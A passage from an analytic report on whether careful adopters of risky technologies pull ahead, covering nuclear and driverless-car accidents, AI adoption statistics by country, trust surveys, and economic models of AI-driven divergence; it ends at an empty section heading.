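Countries that had accidents did not always fall behind permanently. Chernobyl did less lasting damage to Russia's position as a reactor supplier than to nuclear power in Italy. Russia inherited much of the Soviet nuclear industry and became the world's leading exporter of reactors, with projects in countries including Turkey, Bangladesh and Egypt. It sells a different and safer design from Chernobyl's, and buyers were willing to distinguish the new reactors from the old ones. Russia also offers fuel,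 help with operation and cheap state loans, which made its reactors more attractive.

### China's record in nuclear safety

China had 13 operating reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident and more than 55 by 2025. After the accident it paused to review its existing plants, required newer designs for future ones and kept new construction on the coast. It still built reactors faster than any other country. This could mean that careful regulation supports rapid adoption, or that a state can build quickly for many years before weak regulation causes an accident.

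Foreign inspectors' findings give some support to the first explanation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reviews national regulators at their governments' request, found that China's government gave its nuclear safety regulator strong support, including money and staff. *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*, in the trade publication Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the reviewers also praised the regulator's use of AI tools for oversight and its regular meetings with senior industry managers. But they recommended a comprehensive programme for overseeing safety culture, the habits and attitudes that lead staff to report problems and put safety before production. They also asked for a documented process for planning inspections.

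A commentary from the security policy website New Paradigms Forum supports the second explanation, arguing that Chinese officials have favoured expansion over safety and reliability and that regulators have not kept up with the industry's growth. The IAEA's findings don't fully answer this criticism, because peer reviewers can examine a regulator's rules, budget and procedures more easily than the daily work on dozens of construction sites. The programme they recommended concerns that daily work.

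China's atomic energy law, which took effect in January 2026, gives operators primary responsibility for safety, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The law also sets standards for the whole fuel cycle. But the largest nuclear operators belong to the same government that wants rapid growth, so making them responsible does not place the losses from an accident on anyone independent of that government.

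China's lack of a serious reactor accident does not show that its nuclear programme is careful, because such accidents are rare even in badly run industries. China builds reactors quickly partly because state banks lend cheaply and builders gain experience by repeating similar designs at successive sites. These advantages would help even a careless programme.

### Helping a rival to be safe

A country that could suffer from a rival's accident has a reason to help prevent it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Ding studied when states share technology that makes nuclear weapons safer and more secure. One example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea in the 1960s, during the Cold War, but in the 1990s the United States declined to share such technology with China.

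Ding argues that a common interest in preventing accidents is not enough to explain when states share safety technology. An official can describe the general idea of a weapon lock in a speech or a private conversation, but fitting a sophisticated lock to a particular weapon requires engineers to exchange detailed knowledge, much of it unwritten. In doing so, they might reveal how the weapon works. States are therefore more likely to transfer complex safety technology when their scientists have already built trust through regular contact.

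*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how American and Chinese nuclear scientists began working together after the political opening of the early 1970s. Cooperation on nuclear power and on civil safety and security followed. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that China was a latecomer eager to learn, while the Americans were eager to resume exchanges that had stopped in 1949. Contact between the scientists made cooperation possible, but it did not lead the United States to share every safety technology China wanted.

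This kind of assistance has a mixed effect on the case that safe adopters will pull ahead. It reduces the chance of an accident that would discredit everyone's systems, but it also gives a follower some of the safety knowledge that might otherwise have been the leader's advantage.

### Driverless cars

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the vehicles were unsafe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service after spending more than $10 billion.

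California did not suspend Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. Waymo reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026. Similarly, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in 2018 after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, but Waymo opened a paid service in the state later that year.

These cases fit the argument for safe adoption better than the Comet does, because regulators blamed one company and a competitor kept growing. Waymo also has evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The result depends partly on how they estimated human crash rates, and it doesn't show how much safer Waymo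 was than Cruise.

Waymo had other reasons to succeed. It began as a Google project in 2009, and Alphabet could pay for years of losses. Cruise's closure also removed Waymo's closest American competitor. California punished Cruise for withholding information as well as for the crash. Cruise might have kept its permits, or recovered them sooner, if it had disclosed the dragging at once.

Both companies were American, so their competition is weak evidence about whether a careful country gains on a careless one. It does show that having more than one supplier can help a country keep adopting a technology after an accident. The United States lost Cruise's service, but regulators were willing to leave another company's cars on the road. If California had depended on Cruise alone, or had banned all driverless taxis, adoption there would have stopped.

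The suspension also did not stop the technology from spreading in China. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, reported a peak of 250,000 fully driverless rides in a week in October 2025. Chinese services benefited from cheaper vehicles and from local governments that set aside areas for them. Other Chinese companies have taken their taxis to the Gulf states. Buyers there can judge a service by its local performance and price, which may matter more to them than a crash in San Francisco.

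Chinese regulators responded more broadly to an accident at home. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver, and three people died. The industry ministry soon told all carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous driving" and restricted the testing of new software on customers. Xiaomi's accident therefore hurt its competitors too. The ministry still approved the first two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions, with a driver ready to take over, in December 2025.

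American rules for driverless cars have become looser in some ways and stricter in others. In 2025 the federal road safety regulator reduced some of its crash-reporting requirements and made it easier for companies to seek exemptions for vehicles without ordinary controls. California passed a law that lets police issue notices to the operators of driverless cars that break traffic rules, starting in July 2026. Lighter reporting requirements lower companies' costs but give regulators and passengers less information to tell a careful service from a careless one.

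### When the careful adopter gains

Public investigations made it easier to place blame in aviation. When investigators traced the Comet's crashes to metal fatigue and the Electra's to its wings, airlines could see that other aircraft did not share the fault. Waymo benefited in a similar way when California set out its complaints against Cruise. A careful adopter needs outsiders to see how its systems differ from the one that failed, and they may not accept its own assurances. Foreign regulators, for example, refused to wait for the American judgement on the 737 MAX despite the Americans' long experience.

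Adoption also depends on who would be harmed by the worst possible accident. Most victims of an air crash were on board, and passengers can avoid a particular aircraft. People near a nuclear plant may lose their homes whether or not they use its electricity, so they have reason to object even to a well-run reactor. A moderately unreliable office assistant is more like the airliner, because most of its failures affect the organisation using it. An AI system that many people believed could escape control would be more like the reactor, and an accident in one state could lead voters elsewhere to reject even careful projects.

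AI also makes it harder to say who is at fault for an accident. Hospitals in ten countries may run the same model, but only some may have careful staff and thorough checks. If the model is faulty, the careful hospitals may have to stop using it too, much as BOAC had to ground its Comets. They will recover faster if they have kept records of its performance and can move to another supplier. If the accident came from one hospital's poor supervision, the others have a better chance of continuing to use the model, provided an investigator can establish this before their governments act.

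## What adoption statistics and trust surveys show

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, reached the general public only with ChatGPT in late 2022, so statistics on its use cover a very short period compared with the decades over which airliners and nuclear reactors have spread. These statistics can still show which countries started fastest and whether the others are keeping up.

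The most useful comparisons come from Microsoft, Anthropic and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Microsoft estimates the share of people in each country who use AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publishes data on how heavily each country uses Claude. The OECD collects official surveys of firms and individuals.

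### How many people use AI

Microsoft defines a user as anyone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. It starts from telemetry, the anonymised usage records its software sends to the company. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts these records for differences in device access and phone use to estimate use in 147 economies.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put worldwide AI use at 17.8%. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) put the second-quarter figure at 18.8% of the working-age population. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) ranked the United Arab Emirates first in the world for generative AI use in the second quarter, at 73.3%, while ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* placed Finland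 at the tail end of the Nordic countries. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) also published second-quarter figures at the country level.

| Country | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33% |
| Denmark | 31.2% | 32.4% |
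| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |

The United States ranked 21st, although its companies develop most of the leading models. This fits Ding's view that a country can lead in invention without leading in diffusion.

AI use in the Emirates rose from 59.4% in the first half of 2025 to 73.3% a year later. The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) links the country's lead to a government campaign. The federal government wants AI agents to deliver half of its services within two years and plans to train 80,000 employees to use them. Schools teach AI from kindergarten. Abu Dhabi has also given 35,000 government employees access to Microsoft's Copilot, so Microsoft's adoption figures partly measure use of a product it sells.

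Better models have also raised use within months. Use in South Korea grew by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. Microsoft gives a similar explanation for Japan, where models' scores on professional examinations in Japanese rose from about 51% to over 90%. Misra and colleagues found a sharp rise in use after DeepSeek's launch in early 2025. Microsoft attributes these increases to capability and language, and does not mention safety. Capability and safety overlap somewhat, because a model that makes fewer mistakes in Korean is also more reliable for Koreans.

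### Whether the gap is widening

Microsoft reports a growing gap in AI adoption between the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and the poorer countries. The *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), the first edition to compare the two halves of 2025, called it a "widening divide". The figures look different if one measures the gap as the ratio of the two adoption rates instead of the difference between them.

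| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points grew by more than 25%, while the ratio hardly changed. In the latest quarter, adoption grew proportionally slightly faster in the South, by about 5.2% compared with 4.7% in the North. Rounding alone could explain the small fall in the ratio.

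The gap in adoption between countries, measured in percentage points, usually widens early in a technology's spread, even if every country eventually reaches the same level. Use of a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. For example, if use in two countries passes through 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95% at three-year intervals, and one country starts three years after the other, the gap between them grows from 13 points to 32 and later shrinks to 13.

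| Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 5% | 13 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 18% | 32 | 2.8 |
| 82% | 50% | 32 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 82% | 13 | 1.2 |

The follower is three years behind throughout. The gap in points more than doubles and then closes only because both countries move along the curve. A wider gap in points in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that rich countries are pulling away for good.

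The steady ratio is some reason for concern, however, because it should fall as the leader moves up the curve. If the South had followed the same curve as the North at the same speed, with everyone eventually using AI, it would have reached about 17.0% by mid-2026, based on the North's growth since early 2025, and the ratio would have fallen to about 1.69. The South reached only 16.2%, so it seems to be falling slightly further behind. But the shortfall is less than one percentage point over little more than a year, and measurement error could be larger than that.

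The largest such error probably concerns China. Microsoft appears to count China in the South, judging by its averages for the world, the North and the South, and China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age population. Microsoft's measure does not yet cover some newer AI services, but ETN reports that the next edition will include more of them, which should raise China's figure in particular. If the revision added ten percentage points to China's rate, the South's average would rise by more than two points, and the gap between North and South would be about as wide as it was in 2025.

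Much of the difference in AI use between North and South comes from access to the internet, which about 90% of people in the North use and 66% in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives rates of roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South, and lowers the ratio from 1.79 to about 1.3. This is approximate because the internet figures are for 2024 and include all ages, but it suggests that people in the South who are already online are not much less likely to use AI than those in the North. Misra and colleagues similarly see "substantial latent demand" in poorer countries.

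Language is another obstacle. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages are scarce in training data, even after adjusting for income and internet access. This obstacle may shrink as models improve. Laos was among the fifteen economies where the share of users grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026, with an increase of 31%.

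### Claude use and national income

Anthropic compares a country's share of all Claude use with its share of the working-age population in the countries covered. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In Anthropic's September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria did. This gap is much larger than the one Microsoft finds between North and South, partly because Anthropic measures how much people use the product as well as how many use it, and partly because Singapore and Nigeria are single countries near opposite ends of the range.

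Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher output per person tended to have 0.7% higher use, so a country with twice the output per person would tend to have about 60% more use. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that use was still uneven across countries and still higher in richer ones. Within the United States, use had become more even, and if that pace continued, the states would reach equal use per person in two to five years. But the states share a language, a currency and a national market, so their progress is weak evidence of how fast poorer countries might catch up.

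India had the second-highest total use of Claude in the January edition, even though its use per person was low. Totals also matter for competition between states, because a small rich country can lead the per-person rankings without much affecting the balance of economic or military power. A large country can have tens of millions of skilled users and still rank near the bottom.

Claude is also a single product, and Anthropic does not offer it in China or Russia. A country whose people prefer a cheaper or more familiar competitor will score low even if many of them use AI.

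### How many firms use AI

In official surveys in 2025, 20.2% of firms in the OECD countries with data said they used AI (OECD, 2026). The share was 52% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones, according to the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

Adoption has been fast. In the European Union, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The US Census Bureau found that 17% to 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The two figures are hard to compare because the American survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which tend to use AI less. National statistical offices also differ in how they define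 AI and what they ask about it, as *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys* shows.

Counting the firms that use AI changes which countries seem to lead. Denmark had the highest rate in the European Union in 2025, at 42% of firms, followed by Finland at 37.8%. Yet in Microsoft's second-quarter figures, Denmark ranked 22nd in the world and Finland 30th. Use by firms is probably more relevant to the case for safe adoption, since most productivity gains would have to come through firms. But a firm counts as a user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do.

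Surveys of individuals also differ from Microsoft's estimates. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, cites OECD data showing that 36.8% of people used generative AI in 2025, well above Microsoft's estimate for the North. For Italy, Microsoft's estimate is the higher one, at 27.8% for the second half of 2025, while Eurostat found that 19.9% of Italians had used generative AI in the previous three months. Age explains some of this difference, because Eurostat's survey includes people up to 74, and in the OECD data only 14% of those aged 55 to 75 had used generative AI. Still, when two measures of the same country differ by eight points, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one country is ahead of another.

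### What the statistics leave out

None of these statistics measures depth of use well. A student who asks ChatGPT one question and an engineer who works with AI all day can each count as one user. AIport's *AI diffusion or AI visibility*, a critical blog post, claims that Microsoft excludes people who spend less than 90 minutes a month on the services it tracks. If so, Microsoft's measure leaves out the lightest users but still does not separate moderate from intensive use.

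The OECD surveyed 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries to measure how deeply they had adopted AI. Inc. Arabia reports that 61% used AI but that 76% were "early-stage adopters". The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) says that most used off-the-shelf products and few had worked AI securely into their operations. The survey recruited firms online, so it probably over-represented those comfortable with technology. Official surveys in 2025 found that only 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized ones used AI.

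Usage figures also do not measure output. The gains may come only after firms reorganise, as with electric motors in Ding's account. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly argues that weak skills, management and institutions keep people in poorer countries from turning access into productivity. Growth models try to estimate how large the gains might become.

Much AI use never appears in the data. Microsoft's estimates cover people who open an AI product, so they can miss a bank's software that automatically sends thousands of requests to a model. Armed forces and intelligence agencies often run AI on closed networks, and they have good reasons not to report it. A state could therefore have low civilian use and an army that relies heavily on AI. These series also don't record whether people used AI safely, so an unsafe hospital system adds as much to the count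 as a safe one.

### The jobs people do

A country's mix of jobs predicts a great deal of its AI use. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, started with estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up, which economists call its exposure. They then calculated each country's exposure as

*E* = *s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*e*ₙ,

where *s* is the share of workers in an occupation and *e* is that occupation's exposure. They had data for 40 groups of occupations in 141 countries. Luxembourg, with its many bankers, scored highest at 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, scored lowest at 0.14. Office and other knowledge-intensive jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States and 14% in India.

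Exposure accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in Anthropic's data, 61% in Microsoft's and 81% in OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use. An increase of 0.10 in exposure went with twelve times as much Claude use per person and about 20 points more use in Microsoft's figures. But exposure explained almost no further variation once Murugan and colleagues accounted for a country's income and share of white-collar workers. Their index therefore adds little to the fact that rich countries with many office workers use AI more.

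This leaves less for safety to explain. Much of the present adoption gap reflects advantages that countries had before generative AI existed, because governments cannot quickly change people's incomes or occupations. Safety could account for some of the rest, but so could language, education, prices, government campaigns and errors in the data. Some of the apparent effect of income could also be due to safety, because richer countries tend to have stronger regulators. Murugan and colleagues had no job data for China, which makes their results less useful for understanding the rivalry that most concerns American officials.

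*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses data on employees in 35 European countries. It finds that the country where people worked still affected their use of AI after controlling for education, occupation, industry and workplace size. Employees in jobs exposed to AI were more likely to actually use it in more digitally intensive countries, rather than simply in richer ones, and training also seemed to help. This fits Ding's emphasis on skills, although countries that provide more training may differ in other ways.

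### Trust and use

Surveys mostly show that countries with more trust in AI use it less, the opposite of what we would expect if trust drove adoption. Murugan and colleagues note that people in advanced economies generally trust AI less, and see less benefit in it, than people in developing ones.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in India and Nigeria were among the most trusting, but both countries score very low on Anthropic's index. Finns were among the least trusting, though Finnish firms are among the keenest users of AI in Europe.

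The Melbourne survey found more use where trust was higher. In emerging economies, 72% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, against 49% in advanced economies. This contradicts Microsoft's figures, probably because of the sample. The researchers surveyed people online, and in poor countries people who answer online surveys are more educated and more urban than average. They may well use AI as much as office workers in Europe, while farmers and market traders don't appear in the survey.

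Ipsos, a polling company, asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries in 2024 whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Thailand had one of the highest shares of people who said yes, and Canada, the United States and the Netherlands had the lowest.

| Country | See more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2024) | Use AI (Microsoft, first quarter of 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 77% | 12.4% |
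| Canada | 40% | 37.3% |
| United States | 39% | 31.3% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 42.1% |

Edelman, a public relations firm, found a similar pattern when it surveyed about 5,000 people in five countries in 2025. 87% of Chinese respondents and 67% of Brazilians trusted AI, but only 39% of Germans, 36% of Britons and 32% of Americans did. Britons trusted AI slightly less than Germans did but used it more, with 42.2% using it in Britain and 31.1% in Germany, according to Microsoft's first-quarter figures.

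Trust in regulators doesn't match AI use any better. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did, compared with 44% in the United States.

These comparisons do not show that distrust helps adoption, because differences in income could hide a positive effect of trust. Rich countries have more computers and office jobs, which raise use, and their people may also be more worried about losing those jobs. To find an effect of trust, researchers would have to compare countries with similar incomes and job mixes, or follow the same countries over time. The Melbourne researchers had also surveyed 17 of their countries in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. People there had since become less trusting and more worried, yet adoption had grown, although it might have grown more if they had trusted AI.

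Even in a country where both trust and use are high, such as the United Arab Emirates, it would be hard to attribute either to safety. People may come to trust AI because they use it and it helps them. A government campaign can also raise both trust and use. People can also misjudge how safe a system is. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without checking it, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes at work.

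People in different countries also use many of the same AI products. An office worker in Abu Dhabi can use the same version of ChatGPT as one in Berlin, so the model's safety cannot explain why one country uses it more than another. Differences in how carefully employers and governments use it might explain the gap, but no international data series measures them.

### Whether assurance or regulation changes adoption

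In the Melbourne survey, 83% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had assurances such as human oversight, monitoring or independent checks. This supports Nguyen's argument that assurance opens markets, but respondents could ask for more safeguards without giving anything up, and many of them already used AI without these assurances.

Eurostat found that firms most often cited a lack of skills as an obstacle to using AI (70.3%), followed by uncertainty about the legal consequences and concerns about data protection. A firm that doesn't know who is liable for a mistake might adopt AI sooner if the law were clearer, even if it were also stricter. Regulation also does not seem to be the main cause of differences in adoption within the European Union. Danish and Italian firms work under largely the same European rules on data and AI, but 42% of Danish firms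 use AI, compared with 16.4% of Italian firms. This comparison cannot show whether adoption in both countries would be higher or lower under different rules.

An experiment can separate the effect of regulation from the effects of income and skills. Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, randomly showed different proposed AI rules to more than a thousand American managers. Reading about regulation made managers care more about safety, privacy and transparency. It also made them plan to adopt less AI, and to spend more on planning their use of it and less on training and software. This counts against the claim that safety rules speed up adoption, at least at first. But the managers only stated their intentions, and reading about a rule makes its costs clear at once. Any benefit from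 customers' greater trust or from avoiding accidents would come too late for such an experiment to measure.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, until it had added age checks and more information about privacy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Internet searches and network data suggested that many Italians had found ways around the block.

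Italy's block on ChatGPT supports the claim that an unsafe product can lead to a ban, but it hurt adoption only briefly. By early 2026, Microsoft put AI use in Italy at 30.2%, close to the 31.1% in Germany, which never blocked ChatGPT. Eurostat's lower figures for Italian individuals and firms could reflect a lasting effect, but Italy already lagged behind much of Europe in digital skills before the ban.

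## Economic models of a widening gap

To estimate how much richer or more powerful AI makes a country, economists need a model of how AI use affects output, but they disagree about most of the numbers such a model requires.

Economic models of a widening gap usually start with AI's effect on productivity. A simple way to estimate this effect is to multiply the share of work that AI can affect by the share of that work worth automating and by the labour cost saved, then scale the result down because wages are only part of costs. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimates of this kind for rich economies, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel.

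| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of that work worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

No single assumption differs by more than a factor of three, but together they put the results almost ten times apart.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, collects outside estimates with an even wider range. Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years, Goldman Sachs expects world output to rise by 7%, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements expect a US gain of 20% to 45%. The Council suggests that the lowest estimates have already proved too low, because AI investment added to US output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But building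 a data centre adds to output even if the centre never raises productivity.

### The IMF's model

Cerutti and colleagues, who work at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimate how the gains would differ between groups of countries. They take an estimate for one country and scale it for the others:

*G* = *G*₀ × (*P* × *E*) / (*P*₀ × *E*₀) × *A*

*G* is the productivity gain from AI. *P* is preparedness, an IMF index of infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *E* is exposure, the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect strongly. *A* is access to chips, data and models, and equals 1 when access is unrestricted. The zeros mark the country that supplies the original estimate.

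For example, China scores 0.64 for preparedness and the United States 0.77. In sectors that sell mostly at home, such as health care, education and retail, exposure is 0.43 in China and 0.67 in the United States. Multiplying each country's two scores gives 0.28 for China and 0.52 for the United States, so in the model Chinese services get a little over half the American productivity gain. Low-income countries get about a third of the American gain.

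The model by Cerutti and colleagues then calculates how firms, households, governments and central banks respond. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms build up capital and output rises by more than productivity. In the optimistic scenario, world productivity rises by 2.4% over ten years and world output by nearly 4%.

| Group | Output gain after ten years, high scenario | Low scenario |
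|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Other emerging markets, mainly in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries, but the ratio of American output to theirs rises by only 2.6% in a decade. If American output ends up 5.4% higher and Chinese output 3.5% higher, the ratio of the two rises by only 1.8%. China's official growth rate has recently exceeded America's by more than 1.8 percentage points in a single year.

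Exchange rates would offset some of this widening. AI raises productivity most in rich countries' domestic services. These services become cheaper relative to prices abroad, which lowers the real value of rich countries' currencies. The gap would therefore widen less at market exchange rates than the output figures imply. Income at market exchange rates matters for power because it determines what a state can buy abroad.

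The model doesn't test whether gains from AI build on one another, the second step of the case for safe adoption. Cerutti and colleagues set each region's productivity gain in advance, and nothing a country earns from AI helps it adopt more. World productivity rises by 1.8% in the first five years and only another 0.6% in the next five. The model also leaves out the managerial difficulties of adopting AI and any early dip in productivity while firms reorganise. China may do better than predicted, because the model measures exposure to AI by people's jobs and could miss what AI does for factory robots.

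### How a lead could feed itself

Poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones in the past 25 years. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will instead widen the gap between them, as happened in the Great Divergence, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest during the Industrial Revolution. A lasting divergence would need a mechanism that makes a leader's advantage grow.

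Economies of scale could widen the gap. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* argues that a company can sell a finished model to more customers at almost no extra cost, and that more customers bring it more data, money and skilled staff. American and Chinese companies start with an advantage because their home markets are huge. The report concludes that those who produce and own AI will capture most of the gains. This conflicts with Ding's view that a country gains mainly by spreading a technology through its own economy, but both can be partly right, because a developer may take most of the profit from selling AI while its customers abroad gain more in output than they pay.

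Poorer countries could also lose the usual ways of catching up. Many grew by exporting manufactured goods, and some now sell office work such as customer support online. If machines do this work cheaply in rich countries, the World Bank expects more people in poorer countries to remain in farming and low-skilled services. In a 2022 model by Alonso and colleagues, robots could reduce output in developing countries if they replaced unskilled workers, whose low wages are a large part of what those countries can offer investors. Within a country, a government can tax the winners and support the losers, but no institution does this on a large scale between countries.

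The gap would widen most if AI could do everything human workers do. The Council of Economic Advisers does not analyze this possibility, but cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which output then grows by 45% a year. Growth at that rate, far above the other estimates, would make an economy 41 times larger in ten years. A one-time gain of 45% spread over the same period is less than 4% a year.

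Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, asked in 2025 whether AI could let one country outgrow the rest of the world. Today, a country can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers and scientists to use them. If AI could do their jobs, a larger economy could build more machines and more AI workers, and its growth rate would rise as it grew. A country that started ahead would then keep pulling away, even if its rivals were following the same growth path from further behind.

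Suppose an economy's yearly growth rate is proportional to its output, at 5% for every 100 units. A leader with 100 units grows at 5% at first, while a follower with 80 grows at 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 400 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 1,000 | 286 | 3.5 |

If both economies grew at a steady 5%, the ratio would stay at 1.25 forever. The table also leaves out anything the follower might learn from the leader. If the follower could copy the leader's technology, it could grow faster than its own size allows. No real economy could follow the table's growth path for long, because chips, electricity and land would run short.

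*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) examines these shortages in a model of AI as an instrument of national power. The model is a diagram of causes and effects and does not calculate any quantities. As a country builds AI capacity, it runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. It invests to relieve the shortage, but new supplies take time to arrive, and the power grid can still hold back a country with plenty of chips. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve that flattens when a country reaches its limits, or later if it can draw on foreign models, data centres and workers.

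Clancy and Naugle add a feedback loop for rivalry. A state that fears an adversary's AI power puts more of its own resources into AI, which gives the adversary a reason to damage those resources. They cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example. In this model, a country's lead depends partly on whether it can protect its infrastructure, a factor that economists' growth models leave out.

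The model gives weaker support for a widening gap than its subject might suggest. If the leader reaches its limits first, followers have time to catch up, unless the leader can raise those limits faster than they can. Clancy and Naugle also assume a country's AI power depends on its total computing capacity. A state with vast data centres but few trained users would therefore count as powerful, although on Ding's account it would gain little.

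### Imported models and imitation

Followers can avoid repeating the leader's research by renting its models over the internet, downloading free ones, or building their own from published methods. AI also runs on phones and computers that people already own, and users can easily switch providers. The World Bank finds that, for these reasons, AI is spreading through developing countries faster than earlier technologies did.

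Countries can sometimes skip a stage of technology, as many did by adopting mobile phones without ever building complete landline networks. Cerutti and colleagues add that the mobile payment service M-PESA reached Kenyans who had no bank branch nearby, and that its growth then improved mobile coverage and encouraged new companies. They see DeepSeek's inexpensive models as a sign that something similar could happen with AI.

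The technical lag is short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone could download trailed the best overall by about three months on average. In a November 2025 comparison cited by the Council of Economic Advisers, Microsoft found that only seven countries had developed any of the world's top 200 models, but the furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by just 11 months. The Council also reports that the price of using AI falls by a factor of at least nine each year. A follower that waits a year can therefore buy the leader's present capability for a small fraction of what the leader paid.

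However, imitation depends on access, which another state can restrict. Even a free model needs chips. The Council says the United States has about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the underlying data cover only 10% to 20% of the relevant clusters. It also says developers have trained almost all Chinese models on American hardware.

Cerutti and colleagues model restrictions by setting access to 0.5 for low-income countries and for emerging markets other than China. Those countries' output gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the United States then gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. In another scenario, Asian emerging markets raise their preparedness from 0.50 to Malaysia's 0.63, which increases their productivity gain by about a quarter, but they still gain less than the United States.

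### Why access to a model is not adoption

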